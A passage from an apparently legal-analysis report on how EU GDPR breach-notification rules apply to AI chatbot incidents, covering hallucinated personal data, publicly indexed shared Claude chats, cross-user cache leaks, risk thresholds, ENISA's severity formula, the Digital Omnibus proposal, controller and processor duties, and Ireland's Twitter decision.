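A model might invent a 54-year-old diabetic in Cologne called Thomas Becker, and such a man might exist. The output could then be personal data about him, and if it is wrong, he may have a complaint under the GDPR's rule that personal data must be accurate. But it isn't a personal data breach if no record about him was involved, because Article 4(12) requires a breach of security. This is true even though he might reasonably not care whether a stranger learned of his diabetes through a leak or a coincidence.

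The comparison with and without the person's record also applies here. If the model would have written the same thing without any data about Becker, the details didn't come from his data. In a simpler example from the EDPB, somebody might infer that Connor likes green from the statement that green is a popular colour, but that statement is still not data about Connor.

A provider can't just declare that the model made up an output. A common name and a common illness may well match somebody by chance, but if the output also includes that person's correct phone number, the provider has good reason to check the logs.

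### Conversations that users shared by link

The Claude conversations that appeared in Google results in July 2026 had a different cause. Nolan (2026), in *A trove of users’ seemingly private conversations with Anthropic’s Claude AI chatbot*, explains that the share button creates a snapshot of a conversation with its own web address. *Think before you link* (2026), by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, cites reports of more than 200 conversations in search results. The exposed material reportedly included CVs, private conversations and healthcare information. By the Monday after the discovery, the conversations had disappeared from Google, but Axios' *Users' Claude creations are showing up in Google search* (2026) reports that documents and apps made with Claude were still there.

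Anthropic said that the links can't be guessed or discovered unless people share them, and that sharing a conversation makes it publicly accessible. On that view, there was no breach of security and the disclosure was authorised. The users' best reply is that they authorised something narrower, because the button offered access to "Anyone with a link" and, as TechSpot points out, Claude gave no clear warning about search engines. The people described in the chats had not agreed to any disclosure.

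Anthropic has the better argument on Article 4(12) of the GDPR, because the system gave access to the people its settings allowed. In a cross-user leak, by contrast, no user has chosen to share anything. If Anthropic had published unshared chats, or kept links working after users withdrew them, that would have been a breach. The misleading label fits better under Article 25, which requires privacy-protecting default settings, than under the rules on breaches.

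If an employee publishes a customer list through a shared chat link without permission, the employer may have suffered an unauthorised disclosure even though Anthropic's systems worked properly. Mishcon de Reya advises organisations to handle such exposures through their normal breach procedures.

Shared links also give researchers a rare look at what chats contain. *Chatbot Confessions* (Mollaeefar, Van Landuyt et al., 2026) used an automated check on 100,342 shared conversations from ChatGPT, Microsoft Copilot and Google Gemini. The check flagged 8,131 (8%) for disclosing private data. Of those, 49% involved user identifiers, 40% location data and 3% health data. In longer conversations, 60% of the disclosures came in the last quarter of the conversation.

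The 8% figure is a poor guide to how often leaked text is personal data. People choose which chats to share and may hold back the most private ones. The law also covers much more than the check did, since a provider may be able to trace even a bland chat to its user.

### The 12 and the 1,900

The hypothetical provider has certainly had a breach, because one of the 12 confirmed misdeliveries contained a German patient's diagnosis, which is personal data from anyone's standpoint. The provider still has to check whether the other 11 contain personal data. Anything from its chat app is personal data, because the provider can trace it to a user. It can trace an API request only to a business, so a misdelivered piece of code with no names in it may fall outside the definition of personal data.

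Whether the 1,900 possible exposures count as part of the breach depends on how often the cache fault sent text to the wrong account. The table shows the chance of at least one misdelivery at three made-up rates, for all 1,900 requests and for a business customer that sent 150 of them. The calculation treats each request as an independent event with the same risk.

| Chance that a given request led to a misdelivery | At least one among 1,900 | At least one among 150 |
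| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 in 100 | Over 99% | 78% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 85% | 14% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 17% | 1.5% |

At the middle rate, the provider can be fairly confident that there are more victims than the 12, although it can't name any of the others. The business customer is a controller in its own right and has to decide whether it has suffered a breach. It would probably conclude that none of its text leaked. The same fault can therefore be a clear breach for the provider's own app and a doubtful one for a clinic that uses the API.

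The provider can narrow the range by recreating the fault on a test system with invented users. If 10,000 test requests under Monday's conditions produce about ten mix-ups, the middle row is roughly right.

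## How serious a leak must be before European law requires notice

After a personal data breach, the controller must judge how much harm the breach could do to the people whose data leaked. The GDPR sets a fairly low threshold for notifying a supervisory authority and a higher one for notifying those people.

| Risk to people | Internal record | Notice to the authority | Notice to the people concerned |
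| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unlikely | Yes | No | No |
| Some risk, but high risk not likely | Yes | Yes | No |
| High risk likely | Yes | Yes | Yes |

### The two thresholds

Article 33(1) of the GDPR requires the controller to notify the authority unless the breach is "unlikely to result in a risk" to people's rights and freedoms. A controller that decides not to notify must be able to show why a risk was unlikely, which is hard if, for example, its logs don't show where 1,900 users' text went.

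The harm doesn't have to be financial. ComplexDiscovery's *Content Assessment* lists the harms the GDPR mentions, including discrimination, damage to reputation, loss of control over one's data and the exposure of information protected by professional secrecy. A leaked chat seems more likely to embarrass someone or make them lose a job than to lead to theft from their bank account.

Article 33(5) requires the controller to keep an internal record of every breach, covering what happened, its effects and what the controller did about it. The authority can ask to see this record. The EDPB also recommends writing down the reasons for any decision not to notify.

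Article 34 requires the controller to tell the people concerned, without undue delay, if the breach is likely to result in a high risk to them. The notice must describe the breach in plain language, give a contact, and explain the likely consequences and the controller's response. Its main purpose is to let people protect themselves, for example by changing a leaked password or preparing for a relative or employer to find out about a leaked diagnosis.

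There are three exceptions to Article 34:

- The controller had made the data unintelligible to outsiders, for example by encrypting it. This rarely helps after a cross-user leak, because the service decrypts the text before displaying it.
- The controller has since taken steps that make the high risk unlikely to materialise. A provider might manage this by deleting a misdelivered reply from the recipient's history before they open it.
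- Contacting everyone would take disproportionate effort. The controller then has to inform people just as effectively in another way, such as a public announcement. A banner in the app might do if the logs can't show whose text leaked.

If the authority thinks that a high risk is likely, it can order the controller to tell people.

The UK's version of the regulation has the same thresholds and duty to keep records. The law firm DAC Beachcroft notes that the UK regulator recommends the risk section of the EDPB's guidelines, so the factors below are a good guide in the UK too.

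### What makes a leaked chat risky

In Guidelines 9/2022, the EDPB asks controllers to consider how likely harm is and how severe it would be. Much depends on the type of data. If a breach reveals somebody's health, sex life, religion, political opinions or criminal convictions, the controller should treat harm as likely.

Ordinary data can also be dangerous in the wrong context. Disclosing a name and address usually does little damage, but the EDPB notes that the consequences could be very severe if a birth parent learns an adoptive parent's name and address. A list of customers who have paused their deliveries during a holiday would be useful to burglars. Chats contain a lot of such context. A packing list for two weeks in Crete is harmless on its own, but it could help a burglar if the user's home address appears earlier in the same conversation.

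The risk also depends on how much data leaks. A chat title reveals one topic, while a whole context may include the user's name, employer and marital problems. The risk is higher when these details make the person easier to identify.

The EDPB also considers who the affected people are and what the controller does. Children and other vulnerable people may suffer more from the same disclosure. An email address leaked by a general chatbot reveals little, but one leaked by an app for people with eating disorders reveals something about the user's health.

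More victims generally means more harm, but a breach can severely affect even one person. The small number of victims in a cross-user leak is therefore a weak reason not to report it. A stronger reason is that each text usually reaches only one stranger, whereas anybody can copy a file from an open website.

The guidelines assume that the breach has already happened, so only its consequences are uncertain. When an exposure is only possible, the controller must also estimate the chance that anyone received the text. The controller must assess the breach as a whole, even if that chance is small for any one user.

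### Messages sent to the wrong person

The EDPB hasn't published an example about a chatbot, but it has published several about misdirected letters and emails. Most come from its *Guidelines 01/2021 on Examples regarding Personal Data Breach Notification* (2021). The bank statement in the last row comes from Guidelines 9/2022.

| What went wrong | Notify the authority? | Tell the people concerned? |
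| --- | --- | --- |
| A shop sends two customers each other's shoes and packing slips | No | Not required |
| A course organiser emails a list of 15 participants to former participants instead of the hotel | No | No |
| An insurer puts two customers' letters in one envelope | Yes | No |
| A job centre emails jobseekers a file with the social security numbers of more than 60,000 people | Yes | Yes |
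| A bank sends a customer someone else's monthly statement | Yes | If the risk is high |

The course list showed that two participants were lactose intolerant. That is health data, but the EDPB still thought harm unlikely, so the presumption about sensitive data has limits. The insurer's letter contained no health or bank details, but a stranger received it, and it included a date of birth, an address and facts about the customer's car. A leaked chat with a named user's address and an ordinary dispute with a landlord is about as serious as the insurer's letter. The provider would probably have to notify the authority but not the user.

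The bank statement example is the closest match to a cross-user leak. A customer phones to report receiving a stranger's statement, and the bank has to find out whether a systemic flaw has affected others. If it later finds that more people were affected, it must update the authority and tell those at high risk. A chatbot provider is in the same position when the first complaint arrives, but it must also rule out that the chatbot hallucinated the data.

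### Can a chatbot user be a trusted recipient?

The EDPB allows a controller to treat some accidental recipients as trusted, such as another department of the same organisation or a supplier that the controller often uses. The controller knows such a recipient's procedures and history, so it can reasonably expect the recipient not to read the data, or at least to return or destroy it when asked. Sending data to a trusted recipient by mistake is still a breach, but the risk may be so low that the controller doesn't have to notify anyone.

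A random chatbot user doesn't fit this description. The provider may have their email address and their agreement to its terms of service, but it doesn't know whether they can be trusted with other people's secrets. They will usually have read the leaked text before the provider notices the fault. They may also have taken a screenshot, as users did when they suspected a leak from the Claude API in June 2026.

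If a user reports the leak and agrees to delete the text, the controller can take that as a sign of some goodwill. But the controller can't check whether the user kept a copy. The user might also know the person in the chat, especially if the service has many customers in one town or company.

A leak is more likely to be low-risk when the recipient is a business customer. If a fault sends one clinic's notes to another clinic, the recipient's staff already have a professional duty of secrecy, and the AI provider can ask for written confirmation that they have deleted the notes. With an API, the text may have reached only software. If the receiving company can confirm from its logs that its program rejected the reply as invalid and stored nothing, the risk may be close to zero.

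### MediaMarktSaturn and the unread papers

In case C-687/21, MediaMarktSaturn's staff briefly handed a buyer's credit papers to the wrong customer. The papers included the buyer's address, employer, income and bank details. The company offered him free delivery of his household appliance as compensation, but he sued for damages.

The Court of Justice held that someone claiming damages must prove actual harm. Fear of future misuse can count as harm, but not if the risk is purely hypothetical, as when the disclosed papers demonstrably went unread. The court also held that a mistake by staff doesn't by itself prove that a company's security measures were inadequate.

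A provider could cite this case if its logs show that a misdelivered reply never appeared on anyone's screen. But the judgment is about damages, and the buyer had to prove that he had suffered harm. A controller that wants to avoid notifying an authority has to show that a risk is unlikely. If nobody knows whether the stranger read the text, a claim for damages may therefore fail even though the controller has to report the breach.

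### ENISA's severity formula

Controllers that want a number can use the formula in ENISA's *Recommendations for a methodology of the assessment of severity* (2013). ENISA is the EU's cybersecurity agency, and it developed the method with experts from the Greek and German data protection authorities:

SE = DPC × EI + CB

SE is the severity of the breach. DPC, the data processing context, measures how critical the data are on a scale from 1 to 4. The starting score is 1 for simple data such as contact details, 2 for behavioural data such as habits, 3 for financial data and 4 for sensitive data such as health. The controller then adjusts this score for context. For example, a list of names and phone numbers scores 1 if it comes from a restaurant but 3 if it comes from a pharmacy for people with diabetes.

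EI, the ease of identification, ranges from 0.25 when identifying the person is extremely difficult to 1 when it takes no special research. CB, the circumstances of the breach, adds 0.25 if the data reached known recipients, 0.5 if they reached an unknown number of people, and another 0.5 if someone acted maliciously. ENISA's examples of the known-recipients score include an online service in which some customers could open other customers' accounts.

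A total below 2 is low, from 2 to below 3 medium, from 3 to below 4 high, and 4 or more very high.

A chat title such as "Birthday cake ideas" that appears in a stranger's sidebar without the user's name is behavioural data, but it gives no real insight into the user, so its data processing context (DPC) score falls from 2 to 1. With an ease of identification (EI) score of 0.25 and a circumstances of breach (CB) score of 0.25, the severity is 0.5. Even an unnamed title about living with HIV reaches only 1.25, because the high DPC score for sensitive data is multiplied by the low EI.

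The German patient's diagnosis in the invented example also has a DPC of 4, but its total score depends on what else the leaked note contains.

| What identifies the patient | Calculation | Severity |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A full name that many people in Germany share | 4 × 0.25 + 0.25 | 1.25, low |
| A full name that few people in Germany share | 4 × 0.5 + 0.25 | 2.25, medium |
| A full name that few or no others share, in a small city | 4 × 0.75 + 0.25 | 3.25, high |
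| A full name, date of birth and email address | 4 × 1 + 0.25 | 4.25, very high |

Clinic notes often include a date of birth and contact details, so the most plausible score is near the bottom of the table. At that score, the clinic should notify the authority and tell the patient.

These labels don't correspond exactly to the GDPR's thresholds. ENISA published the method before the EU adopted the GDPR, and it left authorities to decide which score should trigger a notice to individuals. A controller therefore can't assume that a "low" label means it has no need to report, especially for health data. Some lawyers use the formula only as a starting point. For example, Patrick Van Eecke of the law firm DLA Piper presented a tool that combines it with the EDPB's criteria and the exceptions in Article 34.

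The UK regulator, the ICO, has an advisory version that adds the three scores instead of multiplying the first two. With ENISA's values, the unnamed HIV title would then score 4.5 and the fully identified diagnosis 5.25, a much smaller gap. Adding gives sensitive topics more weight when nobody knows who wrote the text. Multiplying seems better for cross-user leaks, since a stranger can do little with a diagnosis they can't connect to anyone, but only if the controller has estimated EI correctly, which is difficult with chats.

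### Where the formula fits chats badly

ENISA's examples for ease of identification (EI) are mostly single identifiers, such as a phone number, a photo or an ID card. Someone scoring the night pharmacist's chat might find no name and choose 0.25, the lowest score, even though her neighbours would recognise her at once. ENISA does tell controllers to consider combinations of details and outside information, but a person or a good program has to read the text to find those details.

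The data categories can also understate the harm a leaked conversation could cause. A signed draft of a resignation letter is simple data about someone's work, so it gets a low score of 1 × 1 + 0.25 = 1.25. But if the letter reaches the user's manager too early, the user could lose their job, and ENISA lists loss of employment among the consequences of a high-severity breach. The controller can raise the score if it notices this risk and explains the change.

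ENISA scores passwords and access keys by the data they unlock, but an AI provider may not know what a leaked key unlocks. Developers often paste code into chatbots, and any key in that code could open a test server or a hospital database.

The formula is weakest for possible exposures, because it measures potential impact and has no term for the chance that a leak occurred. CB is 0 when there is no evidence that anyone misused the data, but for an identifiable patient's diagnosis this lowers the total only from 4.25 to 4, which is still very high. The score would be the same whether the chance of misdelivery was 1 in 2 or 1 in 10,000. A controller can use the formula to rank the texts that may have leaked by potential impact, but must estimate the probability of a leak separately.

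The number of victims doesn't change the score either. ENISA only adds a flag if there are more than 100 victims, so the 12 confirmed misdeliveries wouldn't get one, but the 1,900 possible exposures presumably would.

### The Digital Omnibus

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital laws. According to the European Parliament's summary, *Simplification of the digital legislative framework*, controllers would have to notify the authority only if a breach was likely to result in a high risk, which is already the test for telling the people concerned. They would have 96 hours to notify the authority instead of 72, and would all use the same EU reporting template.

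The main argument for the change is that companies would write fewer reports about minor mistakes and authorities could spend more time on serious ones. The Commission expects the package to save at least €5 billion by 2029, but that figure covers all its measures, not just breach notification.

Notification rates also vary widely between countries. CEDPO's *Comments on EDPB draft Guidelines 01/2021 on Examples regarding Data Breach Notification* (2021), from a confederation of data protection officers, puts the number of notifications per 100,000 people at 388 in the Netherlands, 93 in Germany, 8 in France and 6 in Italy. Controllers must be applying the same threshold very differently, since Dutch companies surely don't lose data nearly 50 times as often as French ones. Shared examples might make practice more consistent, which a higher threshold wouldn't do by itself.

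The data protection authorities supported both changes in a joint opinion that the EDPB and the EDPS adopted in February 2026. Hayes Solicitors' *EDPB and EDPS Back Digital Omnibus Simplification* explains that the opinion favours the higher threshold because raising it would reduce the burden on controllers with minimal impact on people's protection. This support is fairly strong evidence for the proposal, since the authorities would receive less information under it and they opposed the Commission's narrower definition of personal data.

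The extra 24 hours to report a breach may matter less than the threshold for notice. A lawyer at White & Case (2026) welcomed the extra time but expected it to make "very little difference" for most companies, because first reports are brief anyway and the details follow later.

The member states discussed the change in the Council of the EU, which negotiates the final law with Parliament. Recital 39 of a June 2026 Council draft, *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), supports the high-risk threshold and keeps the duty to record every breach. It also has the EDPB prepare the template, a list of circumstances in which a high risk is likely, and a list of those in which it isn't. An entry for misdirected chats would be very useful to AI providers.

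The position the member states agreed on 21 October 2026 (ST 14756/26) includes the longer deadlines and the review of notifiable breaches that Diario Sabemos reported. White adds that the member states want national portals for reporting incidents instead of the single EU portal the Commission proposed.

Parliament's civil liberties and industry committees published a joint draft report in June, according to MLex's *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report* (2026). *Ranking*, by the privacy group noyb, analysed more than 1,000 amendments on the GDPR and online privacy. In December, *Digital Omnibus*, by the Swedish business federation Svenskt Näringsliv, reported that Parliament had paused its negotiations because its largest group, the EPP, was divided. EU leaders had called for agreement by the end of 2026, which now looks very unlikely.

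### What would stop being reportable

Suppose the 12 confirmed misdeliveries in the invented example include a chat-app user's letter to a landlord, with a name and address, and an unsigned request for a recipe. The table compares the duties the controller would have if it had leaked only the letter or only the recipe request.

| Leaked text | Duty today | Duty under the proposal |
| --- | --- | --- |
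| German patient's diagnosis | Notify the authority and tell the patient | The same |
| Letter to the landlord | Notify the authority | Internal record |
| Unsigned recipe request | Internal record | Internal record |
| Possible exposures of ordinary chats | Probably notify the authority | Probably an internal record |

The last row depends on how likely it is that a stranger received something harmful. Leaving out the two clinics, there are 1,600 possible exposures. If 1 in 1,000 of them occurred, one or two of these texts reached a stranger. About 0.24% of the shared conversations that Mollaeefar and colleagues studied disclosed health data. At that rate, the chance that a stranger received such a chat would be about 0.4%. Even if the share among unshared chats were 20 times higher, the chance would be only about 8%. A high risk is therefore unlikely, at least from health data. But today's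 rule sets a much lower threshold, and one or two real people's chats have probably reached strangers.

A clinic with 150 possible exposures and no confirmed misdelivery is a harder case. At the same rate, there is a 14% chance that a stranger received at least one patient's notes. Under today's rule, the clinic would struggle to call a risk unlikely if it accepts that a breach occurred. Under the proposal, it could argue that a high risk isn't likely at 14%. An authority could reply that the harm would be severe enough to offset the low probability, and the wording of the threshold doesn't settle who is right.

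The proposal would also change the effect of poor logs. Today, a provider that can't show where its users' text went has trouble proving that a risk is unlikely, so it has to report. If the duty began only when a high risk was likely, the same lack of evidence could become a reason not to report. The controller would still have to keep a record and be able to defend its decision, but the authority could review that decision only if it learned of the leak from someone else.

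In the invented case, the German clinic is the controller for the only clearly high-risk text. The provider is the controller for its own chat app, where the worst confirmed leak might be the letter to the landlord. Under the proposal, the clinic would tell the German authority about one patient, while the provider might not have to tell the Irish authority about the fault at all.

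## Who must notify, and when the clock starts

Under the GDPR, a company's duties after a leak depend on whether it was the controller or the processor of the leaked data. When the invented provider's cache mixed up sessions, some of the leaked text came from its own chat app and some from clinics that use its API. The provider must decide whether to report the chat-app leak to a regulator. It must also tell the affected clinics, and each clinic then decides whether to report the leak of its own data.

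### One fault, several roles

The provider is the controller of the conversations in its chat app, but only the German clinic's processor for the patient notes.

The provider also holds information about the clinic's staff, such as the name and email address of whoever set up the account. It collects these details to run its own business, so it is normally the controller of that data.

| Leaked data | Provider's usual role | Who decides whether to notify the authority |
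| --- | --- | --- |
| A user's conversation in the chat app | Controller | The provider |
| Patient notes sent through the API | Processor | The clinic |
| Names and emails on the clinic's account | Controller | The provider |
| API text kept for the provider's own purposes | Possibly controller | Possibly both |

Contracts usually state these roles. Under OpenAI's *Data Processing Addendum* (2025), in force since 1 January 2026, OpenAI acts as a processor for its business customers' data. Anthropic's *Data Processing Addendum* (2025) names the customer as controller. These labels are good evidence but aren't conclusive, because under the GDPR the roles depend on who actually makes the decisions about processing.

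Notification also depends on which product was used. Anthropic's *How do I view and sign your Data Processing Addendum (DPA)?* explains that the addendum comes with commercial products such as the Claude API. If a doctor pastes patient notes into a personal Claude account, the clinic has no such agreement covering the text. After a leak, Anthropic would know only the doctor's account, and the clinic might hear nothing unless the doctor admitted pasting the notes.

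### A duty with no risk threshold

Article 33(2) requires a processor to tell the controller about a personal data breach "without undue delay". The EDPB explains that the processor only has to establish whether a breach has occurred, and doesn't have to assess the likelihood of harm first. If the same incident affects several controllers, the processor has to report to each of them.

The provider must therefore tell the clinic even about a leak that the clinic doesn't have to report to anyone. This makes sense because the provider often can't judge the risk. It doesn't normally read its customers' text, and under a zero-retention agreement it may no longer have it. Even with the text, it may lack the context. The message "See you on Tuesday at three, Anna" is harmless from a hairdresser but revealing from a fertility clinic.

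The standard contracts don't help the provider much here. OpenAI lets the customer determine the types of data, and assumes in its addendum that sensitive data will arrive only if a user includes it unexpectedly. Anthropic's addendum lists "None" under special categories of data, which include health data. A provider that relied on these contracts would classify a leaked diagnosis as ordinary data.

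A customer can dismiss a notice of a trivial leak in minutes, but it can't assess a leak it never hears about. The argument for letting providers filter out trivial leaks is that one with thousands of business customers could send so many notices that nobody reads them. The number matters less if each notice gives the request identifiers and times, and states whether the records show a misdelivery or only a possible exposure.

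Article 33(2) applies only once there is a breach, so a provider could argue that it owes no notice to a customer whose text may never have reached anyone. In the EDPB's web-hosting example, the hosting company has to investigate and notify its affected clients, each of which should then be reasonably confident about whether it has suffered a breach. If an AI provider can't determine this from its logs, it is safer to tell the customer what the logs are missing. The customer may have its own records of the requests, and it has to be able to defend its decision to the authority.

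A controller can authorise its processor to notify the authority on its behalf, but the controller remains legally responsible. This could save work if a fault affects hundreds of clinics, although the provider would still need each clinic's help to describe the patients and the likely harm. If the clinics report separately, the EDPB suggests they may want to name the processor. An authority that receives forty reports naming the same provider can see that they probably describe one fault.

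### Copies the provider keeps for itself

A provider may keep some API text after answering, for example to check for misuse. Under Article 28(10) of the GDPR, a processor that itself decides the purposes and means of processing counts as a controller for that processing.

Anthropic's addendum lets it keep customer data after a contract ends if this is necessary "to combat harmful use of the Services". For text that a provider keeps on those terms, the argument that it is a controller seems at least as strong as the argument that it is a processor. Anthropic decides what counts as harmful and which data it needs, and the customer might prefer immediate deletion. However, one can argue that Anthropic is still processing the data for the customer, who agreed to this and benefits from a service that criminals can't easily abuse.

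In its January 2026 privacy policy, as reproduced by the policy-tracking site ConductAtlas, Anthropic calls itself a data controller for consumer use and also when it operates its commercial products and gives customers access to them. It can be the controller of some information about an API account while remaining the processor of the text sent through that account.

After a leak, the provider should find out which copy of the data leaked. If a gateway sent a clinic's live reply to the wrong customer, the provider was acting as a processor. If the text leaked from a store the provider keeps for its own misuse investigations, the provider may have its own duty to notify the regulator within 72 hours, as well as the duty to tell the clinic. If its role is unclear, the provider can notify both.

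A provider that trains its general models on a clinic's text is more clearly pursuing its own purpose, and would struggle to show that it acts only for the clinic. Anthropic's *Commercial terms* rule out training on business customers' content.

### What the contracts promise

The GDPR sets no deadline in hours for a processor's notice, so the contract can make a real difference. *What “Data Incident” Actually Means in the Google Cloud Data Processing Addendum* (Sharp, 2026) quotes Google's clause as in force on 28 April 2026.

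| Provider | When it promises to tell the business customer |
| --- | --- |
| OpenAI | Without undue delay after becoming aware of a breach |
| Anthropic | Without undue delay, and within 48 hours of becoming aware |
| Google Cloud | Promptly and without undue delay after becoming aware |

Anthropic's 48-hour limit is the easiest to enforce because a customer can check whether it has passed without arguing about what counts as "undue" delay. The GDPR and Anthropic's own addendum still require notice without undue delay, so the limit doesn't entitle Anthropic to wait two days once it knows which customer's text leaked.

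Anthropic also promises to follow up, where reasonably possible, with details such as the kinds of people and records affected and their approximate number. Under the addendum, a notice is not an admission of fault, so a legal department has one less reason to withhold it.

OpenAI's definition of a breach is broader in that it expressly covers data handled by its sub-processors, whereas Anthropic's refers to a breach of "Anthropic's security". If a hosting company used by Anthropic mixed up customers' data, another clause would make Anthropic liable for the failure, but a customer might have to argue that the 48-hour promise applied.

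Under all three promises, the clock starts only when the provider itself becomes aware of the breach. A short contractual deadline therefore helps little if complaints about strange replies sit in a support queue for a week before anybody connects them.

### Chains of sub-processors

Many clinics get access to a model through another company. A clinic may buy a transcription tool from a software company, which sends the text to a model provider, which rents computers from a hosting company. The software company is then the clinic's processor, and the model provider and the hosting company are sub-processors.

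Each company in the chain normally has a contract only with the next one. The hosting company may not know that the clinic exists, so each company has to pass the notice to the one that hired it. A September 2024 version of Google Cloud's *Cloud Data Processing Addendum (Customers)* requires a customer that is itself a processor to forward Google's incident notices to the controller promptly and without undue delay.

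If the hosting company, the model provider and the software company each take 48 hours to pass on a notice, the clinic hears about the leak six days after the hosting company discovered it, even though each company may have met its contract.

OpenAI must impose "comparable" obligations on its sub-processors, and Anthropic must impose obligations "substantially as protective" as its own. Neither phrase clearly requires the same notification deadline, and a sub-processor would need a shorter one to leave any spare time. A customer that uses Claude through another company's platform should also read that platform's contract, because Anthropic says the platform's terms govern such use.

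### The customer who received the stray text

A private user who receives a stranger's text has no duty under the GDPR to report it, but should tell the provider and give the request identifier or at least the exact time. Posting a screenshot spreads the stranger's data further. A user who wants to warn others can describe the leak and black out the stranger's text in any screenshot.

A business should first stop any automated use of the reply. If a clinic's software has saved someone else's diagnosis in a patient's file, a doctor might act on it. If the software has forwarded the reply to a patient, the data have reached another stranger.

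The provider may need the text to find its owner, especially if the provider keeps no copy itself. Rather than delete it immediately, the business could sensibly keep one copy that only one or two people can open, send the provider the identifier and a short distinctive phrase, and delete the copy once the provider confirms that it has what it needs. If the business keeps the text for its own use, such as studying a competitor's prompts, it may become a controller of any personal data the text contains.

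OpenAI's *Business terms* require customers to promptly report any unauthorised access to their account or to the services. It is debatable whether this covers a business that receives another customer's reply unasked, but the business has good reason to report it anyway, because its own reply may have gone to somebody else. It should ask the provider to check, since it may be a controller with a breach to report.

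### When a controller becomes aware

The controller's 72 hours start when it is reasonably certain that a breach has occurred, regardless of when the leak happened. It may first carry out a short investigation, during which authorities might not regard it as aware of the breach. The EDPB doesn't set a limit in hours. In its bank-statement example, the bank finishes its investigation within 24 hours, and the EDPB expects longer ones only in exceptional cases. If the controller fails to act on an early warning of what proves to be a breach, the authority may treat this as a failure to notify.

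In another of the EDPB's examples, a third party tells a controller about receiving a customer's data by mistake and provides evidence. The controller is aware immediately. A complaint about a chatbot is usually weaker evidence, since the model may have invented the text. But if the user sends a request identifier, an engineer may be able to compare the generated and delivered replies within minutes. A second user reporting the same thing also makes the complaint much more convincing.

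A provider can't put off awareness indefinitely because its logs are poor. Under the GDPR, controllers should have measures to establish immediately whether a breach has occurred, and the EDPB treats the ability to detect breaches as part of the security duty. An investigation that takes a week because nobody stored account labels could therefore reveal a second failing.

A controller may take longer to become reasonably certain of a breach when exposure is only possible. A business customer with only a 14% chance that any of its text leaked, as in the earlier calculation, can reasonably say it isn't yet certain of a breach, but it must keep asking the provider for better evidence.

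Wyrick's *5 Key Takeaways from the EDPB’s Final Guidelines* warns that once controllers are aware of a breach, they probably can't take extra time for a full risk assessment before notifying, because the EDPB says notification need not wait for one.

### Notice in phases

The first report can be incomplete. Article 33(3) requires the nature of the breach, its likely consequences, the measures taken, a contact and, where possible, the categories and approximate numbers of people and records. If the controller doesn't have everything at once, Article 33(4) lets it supply the information in phases.

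The hypothetical provider could file an adequate first report on the first day. It could state that a cache fault mixed sessions for six hours, that it has confirmed 12 misdeliveries, that about 1,900 other requests may also have been affected, and that it has reversed the change and will send the results of further tests.

If the tests later show that one of the 12 replies contained only stock text that both users had requested, the provider can correct the number. The EDPB says there is no penalty for reporting an incident that turns out not to be a breach. A late report must explain the delay. The EDPB accepts some delay while a controller prepares a combined report on several breaches within a short period, but only if they affect the same type of data in the same way.

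Telling patients or users has a separate timetable. In exceptional cases, the controller may have to tell them before reporting to the authority. For example, if a patient's estranged husband has received her diagnosis, the clinic shouldn't wait for the authority's advice before phoning her.

The maximum fine for failing to notify is €10 million or 2% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. An authority can impose a separate penalty for inadequate security.

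### The Twitter decision

In 2018 Twitter had a bug that, like a cross-user leak, exposed private text without any attack. Some users had protected accounts, which only approved followers could read. If one of these users changed their email address in Twitter's Android app, the bug made their tweets public.

The controller for European users was Twitter International Company, an Irish company, and its processor was Twitter Inc., the American company in the same group. *Inquiry Concerning Twitter International Company (‘TIC’)* (2020), from Ireland's Data Protection Commission, describes how news of the breach passed between the two companies.

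| Date | Event |
| --- | --- |
| 4 November 2014 | Twitter introduces the bug. |
| 26 December 2018 | An outside contractor receives a report through Twitter's bug-bounty programme. |
| 29 December 2018 | The contractor sends its assessment to Twitter Inc. |
| 2 January 2019 | Twitter Inc. starts its security review. |
| 3 January 2019 | Twitter Inc. identifies a potential personal data breach and decides to start its incident plan. |
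| 4 January 2019 | Staff open an incident ticket but fail to add the Irish company's data protection officer. |
| 7 January 2019 | Twitter Inc. tells the Irish company. |
| 8 January 2019 | The Irish company notifies the regulator. |
| 14 January 2019 | Twitter has fully fixed the bug by this date. |

Twitter counted 88,726 affected users in the EU and the wider European Economic Area. It believed more were affected but couldn't identify them because it no longer had all the logs. According to Hunton's *Irish DPA Issues €450,000 Fine Against Twitter for Data Breach*, the count goes back only to 5 September 2017, almost three years after the bug appeared.

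The Irish company argued that it had reported within a day of learning about the breach. The regulator accepted that the company first heard on 7 January, but held that it should have known by 3 January at the latest. The 72 hours therefore ended on 6 January, and the report came about two days late.

The regulator's main reason was that the processor had identified the potential breach on 3 January and then failed to follow its own procedure. If a controller's duty to report depended on its processor obeying Article 33(2), a processor's mistake could excuse them both from reporting on time.

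Twitter blamed the gap between 29 December and 2 January on the winter holidays, since three of the four days fell on a weekend or New Year's Day. The regulator didn't accept this as reasonable. Twitter's service kept running over the holidays, and its users remained at risk.

The regulator also found that Twitter had breached Article 33(5), the duty to keep a record. Twitter had reports and internal messages about the incident, but its main record didn't include why the Irish company learned of it late or how Twitter had assessed the risk to users. The regulator had to ask several rounds of questions to establish the facts.

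In its final decision of 9 December 2020, the regulator fined Twitter $500,000, which it estimated at €450,000, solely for late notice and poor records. It had proposed less, but other European authorities objected and the EDPB told it to increase the amount. Some of those authorities also wanted findings on Twitter's security, but the EDPB decided that it didn't have enough facts to establish further infringements, because the inquiry had looked only at how Twitter reported and documented the breach.

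### Whether a clinic knows what its provider knows

The Twitter decision is a close precedent for the many AI companies organised much as Twitter was, with a European subsidiary as the controller and engineers at an American company in the same group. If the American engineers have found a breach, the subsidiary can't safely count its 72 hours from the day its data protection officer is later told.

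A clinic and its AI provider are in a different position. The EDPB says that, in principle, a controller becomes aware of a breach when its processor informs it. It kept that rule in the 2023 version of its guidelines, more than two years after the Twitter decision, so the clinic's clock still normally starts when the provider notifies it.

Lawyers have read the decision more broadly. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Goodwin Procter Discusses “Constructive Awareness” of Processor Data Breaches Under the GDPR* reads it as meaning that a processor's failures don't excuse a controller from its duties. Constructive awareness means that the law treats an organisation as knowing what it should have known.

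The regulator's reasoning was broad enough to cover unrelated companies, but a small clinic can't rewrite a model provider's incident procedure. If the clinic chose a provider with a clear notice clause and acted as soon as it heard, it would be harsh to treat it as aware on the day the provider found the fault. The clinic's position is much weaker if the provider's notice went to an address that nobody at the clinic reads, because the information had arrived and the failure was the clinic's own.

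### From Fireworks AI to Notion

Two recent attacks show how long news of an incident can take to pass along a chain of companies. Because neither was a cross-user leak, only their timing and the companies' roles are relevant here.

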